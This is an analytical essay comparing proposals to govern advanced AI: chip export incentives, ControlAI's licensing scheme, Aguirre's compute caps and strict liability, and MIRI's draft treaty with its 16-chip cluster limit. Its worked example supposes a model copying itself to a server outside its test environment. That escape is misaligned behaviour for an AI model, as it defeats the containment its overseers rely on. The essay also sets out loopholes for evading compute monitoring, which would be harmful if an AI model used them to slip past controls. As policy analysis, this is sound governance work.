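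The offer would be valuable if it were real. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents that year, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% across the estimate's range. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, finds that the gap is growing. It estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

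SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about one part of China's supply, forecasting that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's processors, will have enough capacity to stop being the bottleneck. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, because processors are of limited use without memory. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, after which the weaker performance of each chip would increasingly hold Huawei back. It still expects Huawei to be three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Belfield thought that the institutions he proposed might take "years or decades" to build, so Epoch AI's forecast may not cover the period in which the incentive would have to work.

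Even though Huawei is far behind Nvidia, its chips could also be enough to train a dangerous model. A developer with a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output, or 88,000 H100-equivalents, could carry out a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. Huawei's less mature software might reduce that rate, and half of the units are a version designed for inference. But even at 20%, the run would pass 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which Belfield's national rules would apply. Withholding foreign chips could therefore stop China from matching the largest American projects but still leave it able to train models above the plan's threshold.

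The Chinese government may also value imported chips less than these comparisons imply. Nvidia's chief executive has acknowledged that the company's position in China has "dropped to zero", according to *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* in Tom's Hardware. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), also in Tom's Hardware, describes shipments of Nvidia's H200 chip stuck in "regulatory limbo" while Beijing promotes domestic suppliers. A government that wants independence from American technology could see a conditional offer of chips as a reason to speed up its own production. Belfield recognised this effect but replied that existing controls already create it.

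Neither plan could put comparable pressure on the United States. US allies make essential parts of the chip supply chain, including TSMC's processors and the lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML, and Belfield considered whether they could use this to win a place in the joint project. He doubted that they could sustain a rival project without the United States, because the East Asian producers depend on it for their defence. If the United States declined to regulate its own developers, it would fail the test that the agreement sets for other countries, but the other members would struggle to withhold chips from it.

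## A Narrow Path: licences for computing facilities, training runs and uses

In October 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan based on the premise that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people. It describes licences in more detail than Trager and colleagues, who offered their three only as an illustration. It also goes into more detail on which training runs are too risky, whereas Belfield gave no test for an "excessively risky" run. In Phase 0, countries pass laws meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, they create international institutions to keep rivalry between states, or a rogue developer, from undoing those laws. Phase 2 uses the time to develop a science of measuring intelligence and of building AI that stays under human control. No country has adopted the plan.

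### The three licences

ControlAI's brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, sets out the national scheme with figures. Several countries have AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. ControlAI proposes turning these into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Track the hardware and check who the customers are |
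| Training | Developers training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Present a detailed plan for reducing risks, including shutdown procedures |
| Application | Developers building applications on a licensed model | Keep any modified model within the safety rules |

An applicant for a training licence would be legally required to match the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Those companies promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

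The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk at the same threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, but does not require permission before training starts. This threshold is ten times the cap in the 2023 treaty by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, which would have banned models trained with that much compute outright. The brief sets no upper limit on the size of a licensed run.

The application licence covers changes to a model after training. Heim and Koessler reported that such changes can greatly improve a model. Applications that brought no significant gain in capability would receive automatic approval. In the US version of the brief, ControlAI would also require applicants to declare the purposes and sectors they would use the model for. This would prevent a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for only one narrow use.

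Automatic approval is probably unavoidable because so many businesses build products on a few models. However, neither version defines a significant gain or specifies who would identify one. If applicants judged this themselves, the licence would be little more than self-reporting.

The regulator could refuse a licence. An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a model or application to be shut down. For the United States, ControlAI proposed a panel of commissioners whom the President would nominate and the Senate confirm, with no more than a bare majority from either party. Industry fees could fund the regulator, as they partly fund the US Food and Drug Administration. This would make it less dependent on annual budgets but give it a financial interest in the industry's growth.

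The US government has not followed this advice. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but kept it within the department and gave it no power to license anyone.

### How a limit on speed limits a training run

The compute licence depends on a facility's speed, while the training licence depends on the total computation in a run. A site running continuously at a peak speed of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would take 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and almost eight years at 40% of that speed. Any single site that could complete a licensable run within a few months would therefore need its own licence, and the regulator could compare its operator's records with the developer's.

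About 100 H100-equivalents provide 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the compute licence would apply to quite small facilities. ControlAI does not specify a numerical precision, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so 50 might be enough. ControlAI closes the gap between the two thresholds that Trager and colleagues suggested by setting the limit for facilities ten times lower and the limit for training ten times higher.

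Speed is no longer much of a constraint for licensed sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40% of peak speed, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three days. The brief sets no maximum speed for such a site, though a regulator could add one. The regulator would have to limit each site to about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 3,200 H100-equivalents, to make a run of 10²⁶ FLOP take at least a year at full speed. Inspectors would then have months to discover an illegal run, but the limit would also restrict every lawful use of the site, including inference.

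A developer could still connect small, unlicensed sites to train a large model. A hundred sites just below the licensing limit could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days at 40% of peak speed, although slow connections between them would probably lengthen the run. The developer would break the law by training without a licence, but none of the operators would have had to track their chips or identify their customer. Belfield's registry would follow each chip from the factory and could reveal purchases of chips for these sites. ControlAI would require only licensed operators to track hardware, so tracking would not cover chips that never entered a licensed site.

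### Bans that apply at any size

The regulator would also enforce four prohibitions, which would apply even to models below the thresholds:

- **Superintelligence:** no AI system may surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- **Unbounded AI:** nobody may develop or deploy a system without a safety case, meaning a robust argument for why it will not use its dangerous capabilities.
- **Breakout:** no system may be able to escape its designated environment. The regulator could also forbid access to outside systems or networks that it considered unsafe, even if the developer had authorised it.
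- **AI improving AI:** AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems, particularly those that people did not write directly.

A developer that broke these rules could lose its licences and face criminal prosecution, and the regulator could delete its systems. The full plan would also let regulators shut down whole projects and dismiss teams.

Like the 2023 treaty's ban on superintelligence, these bans would cover dangerous models that a compute threshold misses. But they are harder to apply in advance than a threshold, because a developer can calculate the size of a training run before it begins but often learns what the model can do only by testing it afterwards. A regulator could accept that delay for most products and order a recall, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as ControlAI believes, finding it after training would be too late.

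Prevention would therefore depend on the training licence and on a regulator's ability to predict which runs might produce a prohibited system. ControlAI refers to "general intelligence benchmarks" for this purpose but does not name any. The plan leaves the science of measuring intelligence to Phase 2, although the Phase 0 ban on superintelligence already requires it.

The safety case has a similar difficulty, because it requires the kind of evidence that Miotti had admitted experts could not yet provide. A strict regulator might then have to reject every frontier model, while a lenient one would accept arguments that nobody could check. The US version of the brief, as printed, forbids systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which reverses the rule and is presumably a drafting error.

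### Is the ban on AI improving AI too broad?

When ControlAI announced the plan online, one commenter argued that it should not include this ban. The commenter thought the ban would address few dangers that the other conditions did not already cover, and that it would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful.

The plan's authors replied that the ban applied only to "found systems", which are AI systems that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code. They said it would not affect most ordinary software and would affect only a very small share of AI activity. A commenter then asked whether this definition included ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, since gradient descent, the standard method for training them, is a form of optimisation.

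Under the ban in *A Narrow Path*, a programmer could still use conventional software to build an AI model. Read literally, however, the ban appears to cover using a chatbot to write training code, and using existing models to generate training data for new ones or to grade their answers. Companies already do all three, so the ban would affect a large part of current AI development.

The commenter's other claim, that the ban adds little, is less convincing. If an AI system could produce a more capable successor within days, and that successor could do the same, a regulator that tested finished models might always be too late. A narrower rule could forbid systems that design and train new models without a person approving each step, while still permitting coding assistants. It would burden developers much less, but regulators would have to check that the people giving approval understood what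 they were approving.

### One developer's path from data centre to release

Suppose a company called Larch wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It rents 20,000 H100-equivalents from a cloud provider and expects them to run at 40% of peak speed, so training will take about 73 days. The provider's site is roughly 200 times faster than the threshold for needing a compute licence, so the provider must already have one, keep track of its chips and know who Larch is.

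Larch needs a training licence before it starts, because it plans to exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which it would pass on the fifteenth day. Its application explains how it will reduce the risks and shut the model down. If the regulator refuses, Larch can make the run smaller or abandon it. The provider's records would help show whether Larch had gone ahead anyway. The brief does not state that providers must turn away unlicensed developers, although this seems to be the purpose of the compute licence.

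Suppose that, during testing, the model copies itself to a server outside its test environment. This breaks the rule on breakout, and the AI Safety Board can order a shutdown. Under the full plan, the cloud provider or the developer would carry this out in an emergency. Another commenter on the announcement worried that they would hesitate because a shutdown is costly, and suggested giving the regulator control of the switch and letting companies sue for damages if it was used needlessly. This would remove the company's incentive to delay, but anyone who broke into the regulator's systems might be able to shut down many models at once.

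If Larch fixes the fault, it needs a safety case before release. A software firm then uses the model to schedule hospital appointments. It applies for an application licence and receives automatic approval, because the product adds no significant capability. In the United States, the firm would also have to declare that it works in healthcare and get any approval health regulators require. If the firm later trained the model to plan and carry out long tasks by itself, it would probably lose automatic approval and need a full review.

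Larch's duties go well beyond counting FLOP, and the US version would let the regulator add standards for cybersecurity, physical security, reliability and insider threats. Neither version makes Larch liable to people the model harms, because the scheme relies on permission and punishment by the state.

### The treaty and the international laboratory

Licences in one country would not stop a developer from moving to another, so Phase 1 adds a treaty and international institutions. An International AI Safety Commission would oversee the common rules, an International AI Tribunal would handle disputes, and a Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would be the joint laboratory. GUARD takes over much of the role that Miotti and his co-authors gave MAGIC in 2023.

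One commenter described GUARD as a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with more attention to international stability and a ban on competitors. The commenter also suggested that GUARD could sell shares and API subscriptions, which might win over the industry and speed up its work. But shareholders would press the laboratory to release products, and a monopoly is meant to remove that kind of pressure. Public funding would suit GUARD better, though it would make the laboratory dependent on its member governments.

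National regulators would still do most of the enforcement, and the plan calls for them to be adequately independent of political decisions. This is hard to achieve even in democracies. In China, where the Communist Party supervises state agencies, a regulator probably could not refuse a project that the leadership wanted. A treaty that included China would need ways to check compliance that did not depend on the Chinese regulator being independent.

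States would also need a reason to join. *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T's 2025 review of the plan's six policies, written for a research competition, concluded that the treaty needed stronger incentives and that the licensing framework was inequitable. A country without large AI companies might reasonably ask what it would gain from limits that preserve other countries' lead. Belfield's answer was to offer access to chips. GUARD could offer a share in its research, but that would be worth little until the research produced results.

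### ControlAI's position in 2025 and 2026

ControlAI was still promoting the plan in 2025, when it called the document its "comprehensive policy proposal" in a submission to the US government, *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025). By 2026 it was emphasising the ban more than the licences. In a February podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, Miotti argued for a global ban on AI systems that can outsmart and overpower people.

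His June 2026 essay for Persuasion explains more clearly how this would work. The United States would prohibit superintelligence at home, then negotiate an international agreement based on "trust but verify", a phrase associated with nuclear arms control. Each member would prevent development on its own territory. If someone outside the group tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or cooperation between their intelligence services.

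Miotti wrote the essay after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because the model could carry out cyberattacks. The Trump administration responded with voluntary reviews of models before deployment. Miotti considered both these reviews and export controls on models far too weak, because they treat AI as a dangerous tool and do not prevent companies from building systems that pursue their own objectives.

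The essay does not mention licences, a FLOP threshold or an international laboratory. ControlAI may not have dropped them, since a short essay for general readers has less room for detail than a plan. But without them the agreement would depend on its definition of superintelligence, and ControlAI's definitions differ. The brief would ban any system that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. The essay describes systems that are "vastly more capable than humans", fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. A system somewhat better than people at most work would be banned under the brief's definition but might be legal under the essay's.

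Miotti based verification on the narrow chip supply chain and on the size of the largest data centres, which use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. He pointed out that the Federation of American Scientists had used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one such data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

Images like these can show that a large site exists, but not what its chips are doing. They would also be little help in finding the smallest sites that need a compute licence, since 100 chips fit in a single room. If the agreement kept the brief's limit for facilities, inspectors would have to find these sites through sales records or informants.

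Miotti also warned that monitoring might become impossible within a few years as algorithms improve and chips become smaller and more efficient. He gave this as a reason to act quickly, but it also casts doubt on the plan's aim of preventing superintelligence for 20 years. A reader of the original plan had called this its primary weakness, because monitoring large data centres does not stop people from finding better algorithms.

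If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, it would fall about a million-fold in 20 years. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would then take about 10¹⁹, which one H100 can perform in less than three hours at full speed. The AI Safety Board could lower its thresholds as this happened, but it would eventually have to license individual chips. The ban on AI improving AI might slow the decline by keeping automated researchers out of the search for better algorithms. Human researchers could continue that search, and neither the brief nor the essay proposes to restrict what they study or publish.

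## Keep the Future Human: limits on computation with developer liability

*Keep The Future Human* (2025) proposes caps on the computing power used to train an AI model and to run it. ControlAI's brief would license large training runs but set neither cap. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He would also hold developers liable for harm caused by their most dangerous systems, even if they had not been careless, and tie safety requirements to what a system can do. He would endorse *A Narrow Path* too, but thinks it would take more political will and coordination than his own plan. No government has adopted either plan.

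### What counts towards the caps

Aguirre sets out the policies in the chapter *How to not build AGI*, starting with accounting for computation. A standards body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States, would define how to measure it. Developers would report the computation for every model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP or runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They would submit documented estimates every quarter at first, and eventually attach a cryptographically certified figure to each output.

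Aguirre's total would cover much more than the one Heim and Koessler favoured, which covers only the first large run. It would include every computation that could have changed the model's output, including data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any other model that supplied training data. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses its answers to train a small one with 10²⁵ FLOP. The small model's total would be 8.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer could not leave out the large run by reporting only the small model.

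The count stops wherever a person has made a "significant change" to the input, and it leaves out trial models that people discard. Developers could exploit the first rule by paying staff to edit AI-written training data and arguing that the edits were significant. But if the rule were read strictly, a developer who trained on new web text, much of which comes from AI systems, might have to include computation by other companies that it cannot measure.

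The number of chips needed to reach a given speed also depends on numerical precision. Aguirre writes that about 1,000 H100s, or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, are enough to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The H100 figure assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but the B200 figure is correct only for 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, a site would need at least 400 B200s. Until the standard specifies a precision, two developers with the same hardware could report speeds that differ fourfold.

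### Why there is a cap on running as well as training

Countries that host AI systems would limit the total computation behind any output to 10²⁷ FLOP and the rate of computation to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and could adjust both limits later. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach the total limit in 292 days. The rate limit equals about 101,000 H100-equivalents working at full speed on one system.

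A training cap limits the computation used to train a model, but not how many copies its owner runs or how fast they work. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the first version of the essay, argued that many highly capable systems running in parallel and sharing what they learn would probably constitute a superintelligence. He also thought that speed alone could end human control, and compared the person in charge to a chief executive whose entire staff work a hundred times faster. By 2025 he had added that the most capable systems need huge amounts of computation for inference as well as training. A developer at the training cap could therefore get better results by using more computation for each answer. The running cap would still matter under some later proposals, which suggest that factories make only chips designed for inference.

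It is less clear that the running cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is low enough. The first version specified neither cap, but estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to process text at human speed. A revised draft proposed caps of 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for running. The 2025 essay raised the training cap tenfold and the running cap ten-thousandfold. By the older estimate, a system at the new limit could run 10,000 to 100,000 copies of GPT-4 working together at human speed. Larger models would allow fewer copies, but the limit still seems high given Aguirre's warning about parallel systems. He concedes that the caps might allow some powerful and dangerous systems, and relies on them mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence.

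Inspectors would also need to know what counts as one system. Aguirre defines the running rate as the computation behind each new output divided by the time since the previous output. A data centre answering a million unconnected customers would have a low rate, because no answer depends on the others. But he also suggests using the cluster's total speed as an approximation, which would put the same data centre over the cap if it had 200,000 H100-equivalents. A workable rule would have to distinguish independent conversations from AI agents that exchange results, and inspectors cannot tell which is happening from the total speed.

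### How the training cap compares with current models

When Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, the training cap was higher than the computation used to train any existing system. The first version cites an Epoch AI estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a fiftieth of the cap. It also reports that the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years, or about 6.3 times a year. At that rate, training runs would grow from GPT-4's level to the cap in just over two years, so the cap was never far above the largest runs.

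There may be no reliable estimate of the compute used to train the leading closed models of 2026, because their developers rarely disclose the size of a run. However, hardware limits are unlikely to be keeping them below the cap. A million H100-equivalents, or about 4% of what Epoch AI expected Nvidia to produce in 2026, would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days at 40% of peak speed. Published estimates also tend to cover only the training of a single model. Aguirre's method would also count earlier models that supplied data, so some developers could be closer to the cap than those estimates suggest. If a developer has already passed the cap, governments would have to choose between withdrawing a product and raising the limit.

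### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The caps would not stop every dangerous system, so Aguirre adds a test based on abilities. He takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the most acute risks come from systems that are strong in all three.

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or take consequential actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system has strong generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some it was not trained for, and can learn new ones. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, though a general system must match them across a broad range of tasks.

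| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that risk stays within set limits, plus requirements such as a permanent kill switch |
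| RT-4 | Above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A self-driving car is autonomous and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is expert, but both are narrow. GPT-4 was general but, in Aguirre's judgement, neither autonomous nor expert. All three would be in RT-1. OpenAI's o3 is general too, and he lists it as strong in intelligence, so it would be in RT-2 or higher.

The difference between RT-2 and RT-3 would often depend on autonomy, which is probably the easiest of the three to add. Developers can turn a general model into an agent by giving it tools and letting it work through a task step by step. Aguirre acknowledges that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive. Several companies now sell such agents, so a regulator applying his definitions today would probably put leading commercial products in RT-3. He had hoped companies would not build such systems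 until they could show the systems were controllable.

A developer needs approval for an RT-3 system before training it, but the test, like ControlAI's ban on superintelligence, is hard to apply that early. A cautious regulator could treat every large general model as RT-3 from the start. That would be simpler and safer, but the distinction between the tiers would then matter little to frontier developers.

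### Strict liability for the most dangerous systems

The same three qualities determine who faces the toughest liability rules. Aguirre would make liability strict for systems strong in all three, so a claimant would only have to prove that the system caused the harm, whereas an ordinary negligence claim also requires proof that the developer was at fault. Liability would also be "joint and several", so a claimant could recover the whole loss from any responsible party and leave the parties to divide the cost. If an AI agent destroyed a hospital's records, the hospital could sue either the developer or the company hosting the model, without working out which made the mistake. The regime would not cover end users.

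Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre doubts that fines alone would deter large companies, especially after years of litigation. He would also let judges halt training or operation that endangered the public.

Developers could return to ordinary liability through a "safe harbour" by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe. An agency or an auditor it had accredited would have to approve the argument. A second safe harbour would cover systems that use little computation, and a credible estimate of that computation would be enough to qualify. Its limits would be at least ten times lower than the caps, so no higher than 10²⁶ FLOP and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A model just below both limits could be autonomous, general and expert and still avoid strict liability. It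 would need approval under RT-3, but only once a regulator existed.

This gap matters because Aguirre wants liability to come before regulation. Developers are already liable for some harm, so legislators could clarify the law before anyone had written detailed safety standards. The EU AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Once regulation was in place, complying with it could become the safe harbour.

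Aguirre accepts that liability is "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risk to the public. A company can pay no more than it and its insurers have, so any harm beyond that amount does not add to the financial deterrent. And no one would be able to sue after the kind of loss of control he fears most. Liability is better suited to harms that victims survive and can still take to court.

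### What the chips would do

Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages to a remote "governor", by default the company that sold it. Each permission from the governor would cover a fixed amount of computation, which would help enforce the training cap. A list of approved connections for each chip would limit the size of a cluster, and therefore the speed of any system running on it. These two controls resemble Belfield's remote enforcement and networking limits. Chips could also produce a certified record of the code, data and computation used in training.

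*Keep the Future Human* would require any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents, to get regular permission to keep working. ControlAI's compute licence starts at a tenth of that speed, but it relies on operators to keep records, whereas Aguirre's proposed governor could stop the chips.

Aguirre thinks existing chips have the features needed for a first version, and that software updates could deliver many of the requirements within about a year. Belfield, Scher and Thiergart expected a longer wait. They disagree with him partly about how much security is enough. He too expects robust controls to require new generations of hardware. Until then, the first version might restrain a company that wanted to keep its supplier's goodwill, but a government could spend years trying to break the controls on chips in its possession.

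The governor would see how much computation took place but not the data or the model, which would protect commercial secrets. It would still have great power over the owners of the chips. Aguirre admits that the scheme looks like nationalising computation, though he prefers it to governments taking over the most powerful AI software. He suggests sharing the power among several governors. If three out of five had to approve continued operation, any three could stop it by refusing. Requiring both American and Chinese approval would let each country shut down the other's largest clusters, which would make the cap very strong but much harder to accept.

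### From an American pause to an international agency

Aguirre's example begins with the US government, whereas most of the earlier plans begin with a treaty or a group of regulators. The government would ask companies based in the United States, doing business there or using American-made chips to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. It would press other countries to do the same and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused.

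Within about a year, the United States would require developers to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and chip makers to add the security features. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and any other country that can make advanced chips. The agreement would create an agency similar to the IAEA, and members would restrict exports of high-end hardware to countries that did not join. Finally, chips would report directly to the agency as well as to their governors, and members would write the limits they had agreed with the agency into law. The agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could guarantee safety.

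The United States would already have a working system to show other governments when talks began. Aguirre thinks verification would require the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. But China would join a system designed in Washington and built largely into American chips. Aguirre recognises that major powers have rarely let others stop them from developing a technology they wanted, so his proposal requires China and the United States each to decide for themselves not to build superintelligence. The US government has not requested the pause that would start the process.

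### Can liability work across borders?

The international stages of this plan include caps, reporting and safety standards, but no common liability rule, so each country would have to pass its own. A developer could train and host its most dangerous system in a country that still required proof of fault, just as it could move to avoid a national ban.

A jurisdiction with a large market could limit this by applying strict liability to every company that served its residents. Its courts could then collect damages from a foreign developer's local assets or from local customers' payments. If the developer had neither, a claimant would need the courts of the developer's home country to enforce the judgment, and a government that regarded the developer as a national asset might not allow it. Aguirre criticises the EU AI Act for weak enforcement against American firms and for exempting military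 AI. A liability law with international reach would be vulnerable to both problems, since governments are usually immune from damages claims in foreign courts over their military activities.

States could instead accept liability themselves. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object into space must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, regardless of fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. Both governments knew whose satellite it was, but investigators might struggle to trace harm done by an AI agent that had copied itself across several countries, or by a stolen model that someone else had modified.

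A treaty could make private claims easier by requiring members to adopt strict liability, enforce one another's judgments and make developers carry insurance. Companies in member states would then have a similar reason to be careful, and would lose some of the advantage of moving to another country. These rules would do much less about a race between governments, because a state that believed its security depended on winning would probably treat compensation as another cost of the project.

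## The MIRI agreement: chips, facilities, training runs and research

Four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the 10²⁷ that Aguirre's plan would allow. It would also restrict research into better algorithms and chips, which ControlAI's licences would not restrict. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, so the agreement would halt progress towards it until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades. No government has adopted the agreement, and its drafters accept that the political will does not yet exist.

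The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council, which would make every decision by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Other states could join the agreement but would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members.

### Three limits on training

Developers could carry out training runs below 10²² FLOP without approval. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and be monitored, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Post-training above 10²³ FLOP would also be banned. Post-training normally means the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's first large run, but here it also includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.

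That wider definition deals with models already over the cap. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 of these, many of which anyone could download. MIRI's team thought states could not stop people from using such models but could stop them from making large modifications. The 2023 compute cap treaty, which has the same cap, would have banned possessing and using them as well.

To get approval for a run in the middle band, a developer would give the CTB its training code, an estimate of the FLOP, and supervised access to its data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then visit the facility to check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Training could not start until both had consented in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. During the run, the CTB could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying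 abilities.

This gives each government direct evidence about the other's training runs, but also lets it see the other's code. Trager and colleagues wanted national regulators to do the inspecting for this reason. The approved list reduces the problem, since a lawful run should contain no new methods to steal. Inspectors would still see valuable data, but they could not take data or storage devices away.

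The procedure would also apply to quite small projects. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and a run that occupied such a cluster for more than about two weeks would need an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The CTB could exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. It could presume approval for them in the middle band, or let them exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Either member of the council could veto an exemption.

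The agreement counts the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers could not lower their total by changing numerical precision. But the limits apply to each run, and the definitions include no rule for adding up several runs on one model. Ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would total nine times the limit without any run exceeding it. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but a developer could split the work into runs below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval. An annex could close this gap by treating successive runs as one.

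### The 16-chip limit and the 25 Gbit/s test

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is far stricter than those in earlier plans. ControlAI would license sites from about 100 H100-equivalents, while Aguirre's chip controls would start at about 1,000.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place or are networked to work together. They also count as one if the connections between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. A company with 12 H100s in each of two buildings can keep both clusters if only an ordinary office connection links them. If a 100 Gbit/s fibre link joins them, the chips form one cluster of 24 and must move to a monitored site.

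The speed test exists because training usually requires chips to exchange a lot of data quickly. If the company found a way to train one model across both buildings over the slow connection, the two sets would legally become one cluster, but an outsider would struggle to tell that this had happened.

Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors could secure and monitor them. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to larger sites, where their owners could use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Each state would give the CTB a register of its covered clusters, including serial numbers and connections, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the CTB's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the CTB certified its destruction.

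### Finding, tracking and monitoring the chips

Locating chips that people already own would be harder than tracking new ones. MIRI's team argued that new production would not soon make the old stock irrelevant, because the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips. Ten thousand hidden H100s could complete a prohibited run in a few days, however many monitored chips existed elsewhere.

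Owners would have to report their clusters, and authorities would compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. They could also interview data centre technicians, buy up broken chips and run sting operations against smugglers. Satellites and electricity data would help find sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The draft also suggests inspecting aluminium smelters and desalination plants, because they use enough power to disguise a data centre. According to the website for the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sites with 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find, it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 would be, and sites with fewer than 100 would be very difficult to find.

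Smuggled chips are a particular problem because they may be missing from the sales records that inspectors would otherwise rely on. MIRI's team estimated that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. With a range this wide, inspectors would struggle to know when they had found them all.

The CTB would monitor new chips from the manufacture of memory and processors until the finished chips were in a declared facility. Any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders, so access to hardware would be a reason to join, as in Belfield's plan. The United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chip-making equipment, even to another member, because a country could otherwise join, build factories and then leave. The council could also limit how many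 AI chips the world produced each year.

Inside the facilities, inspectors would have to tell prohibited training from permitted inference (running existing models). With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can restrict a site to inference. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and re-run some of the declared work. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. This concession might make the agreement easier for governments to accept, but a secret project would most likely be at such a site.

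### How well the limits fit together

At half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

16 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

They would therefore reach 10²² FLOP in about 15 days and 10²⁴ in about four years. Larger clusters would be proportionately faster. The last column gives the expected date, from the draft's Appendix D, by which all clusters above each size will be monitored.

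| H100-equivalents | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 234 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days | Day 10 |
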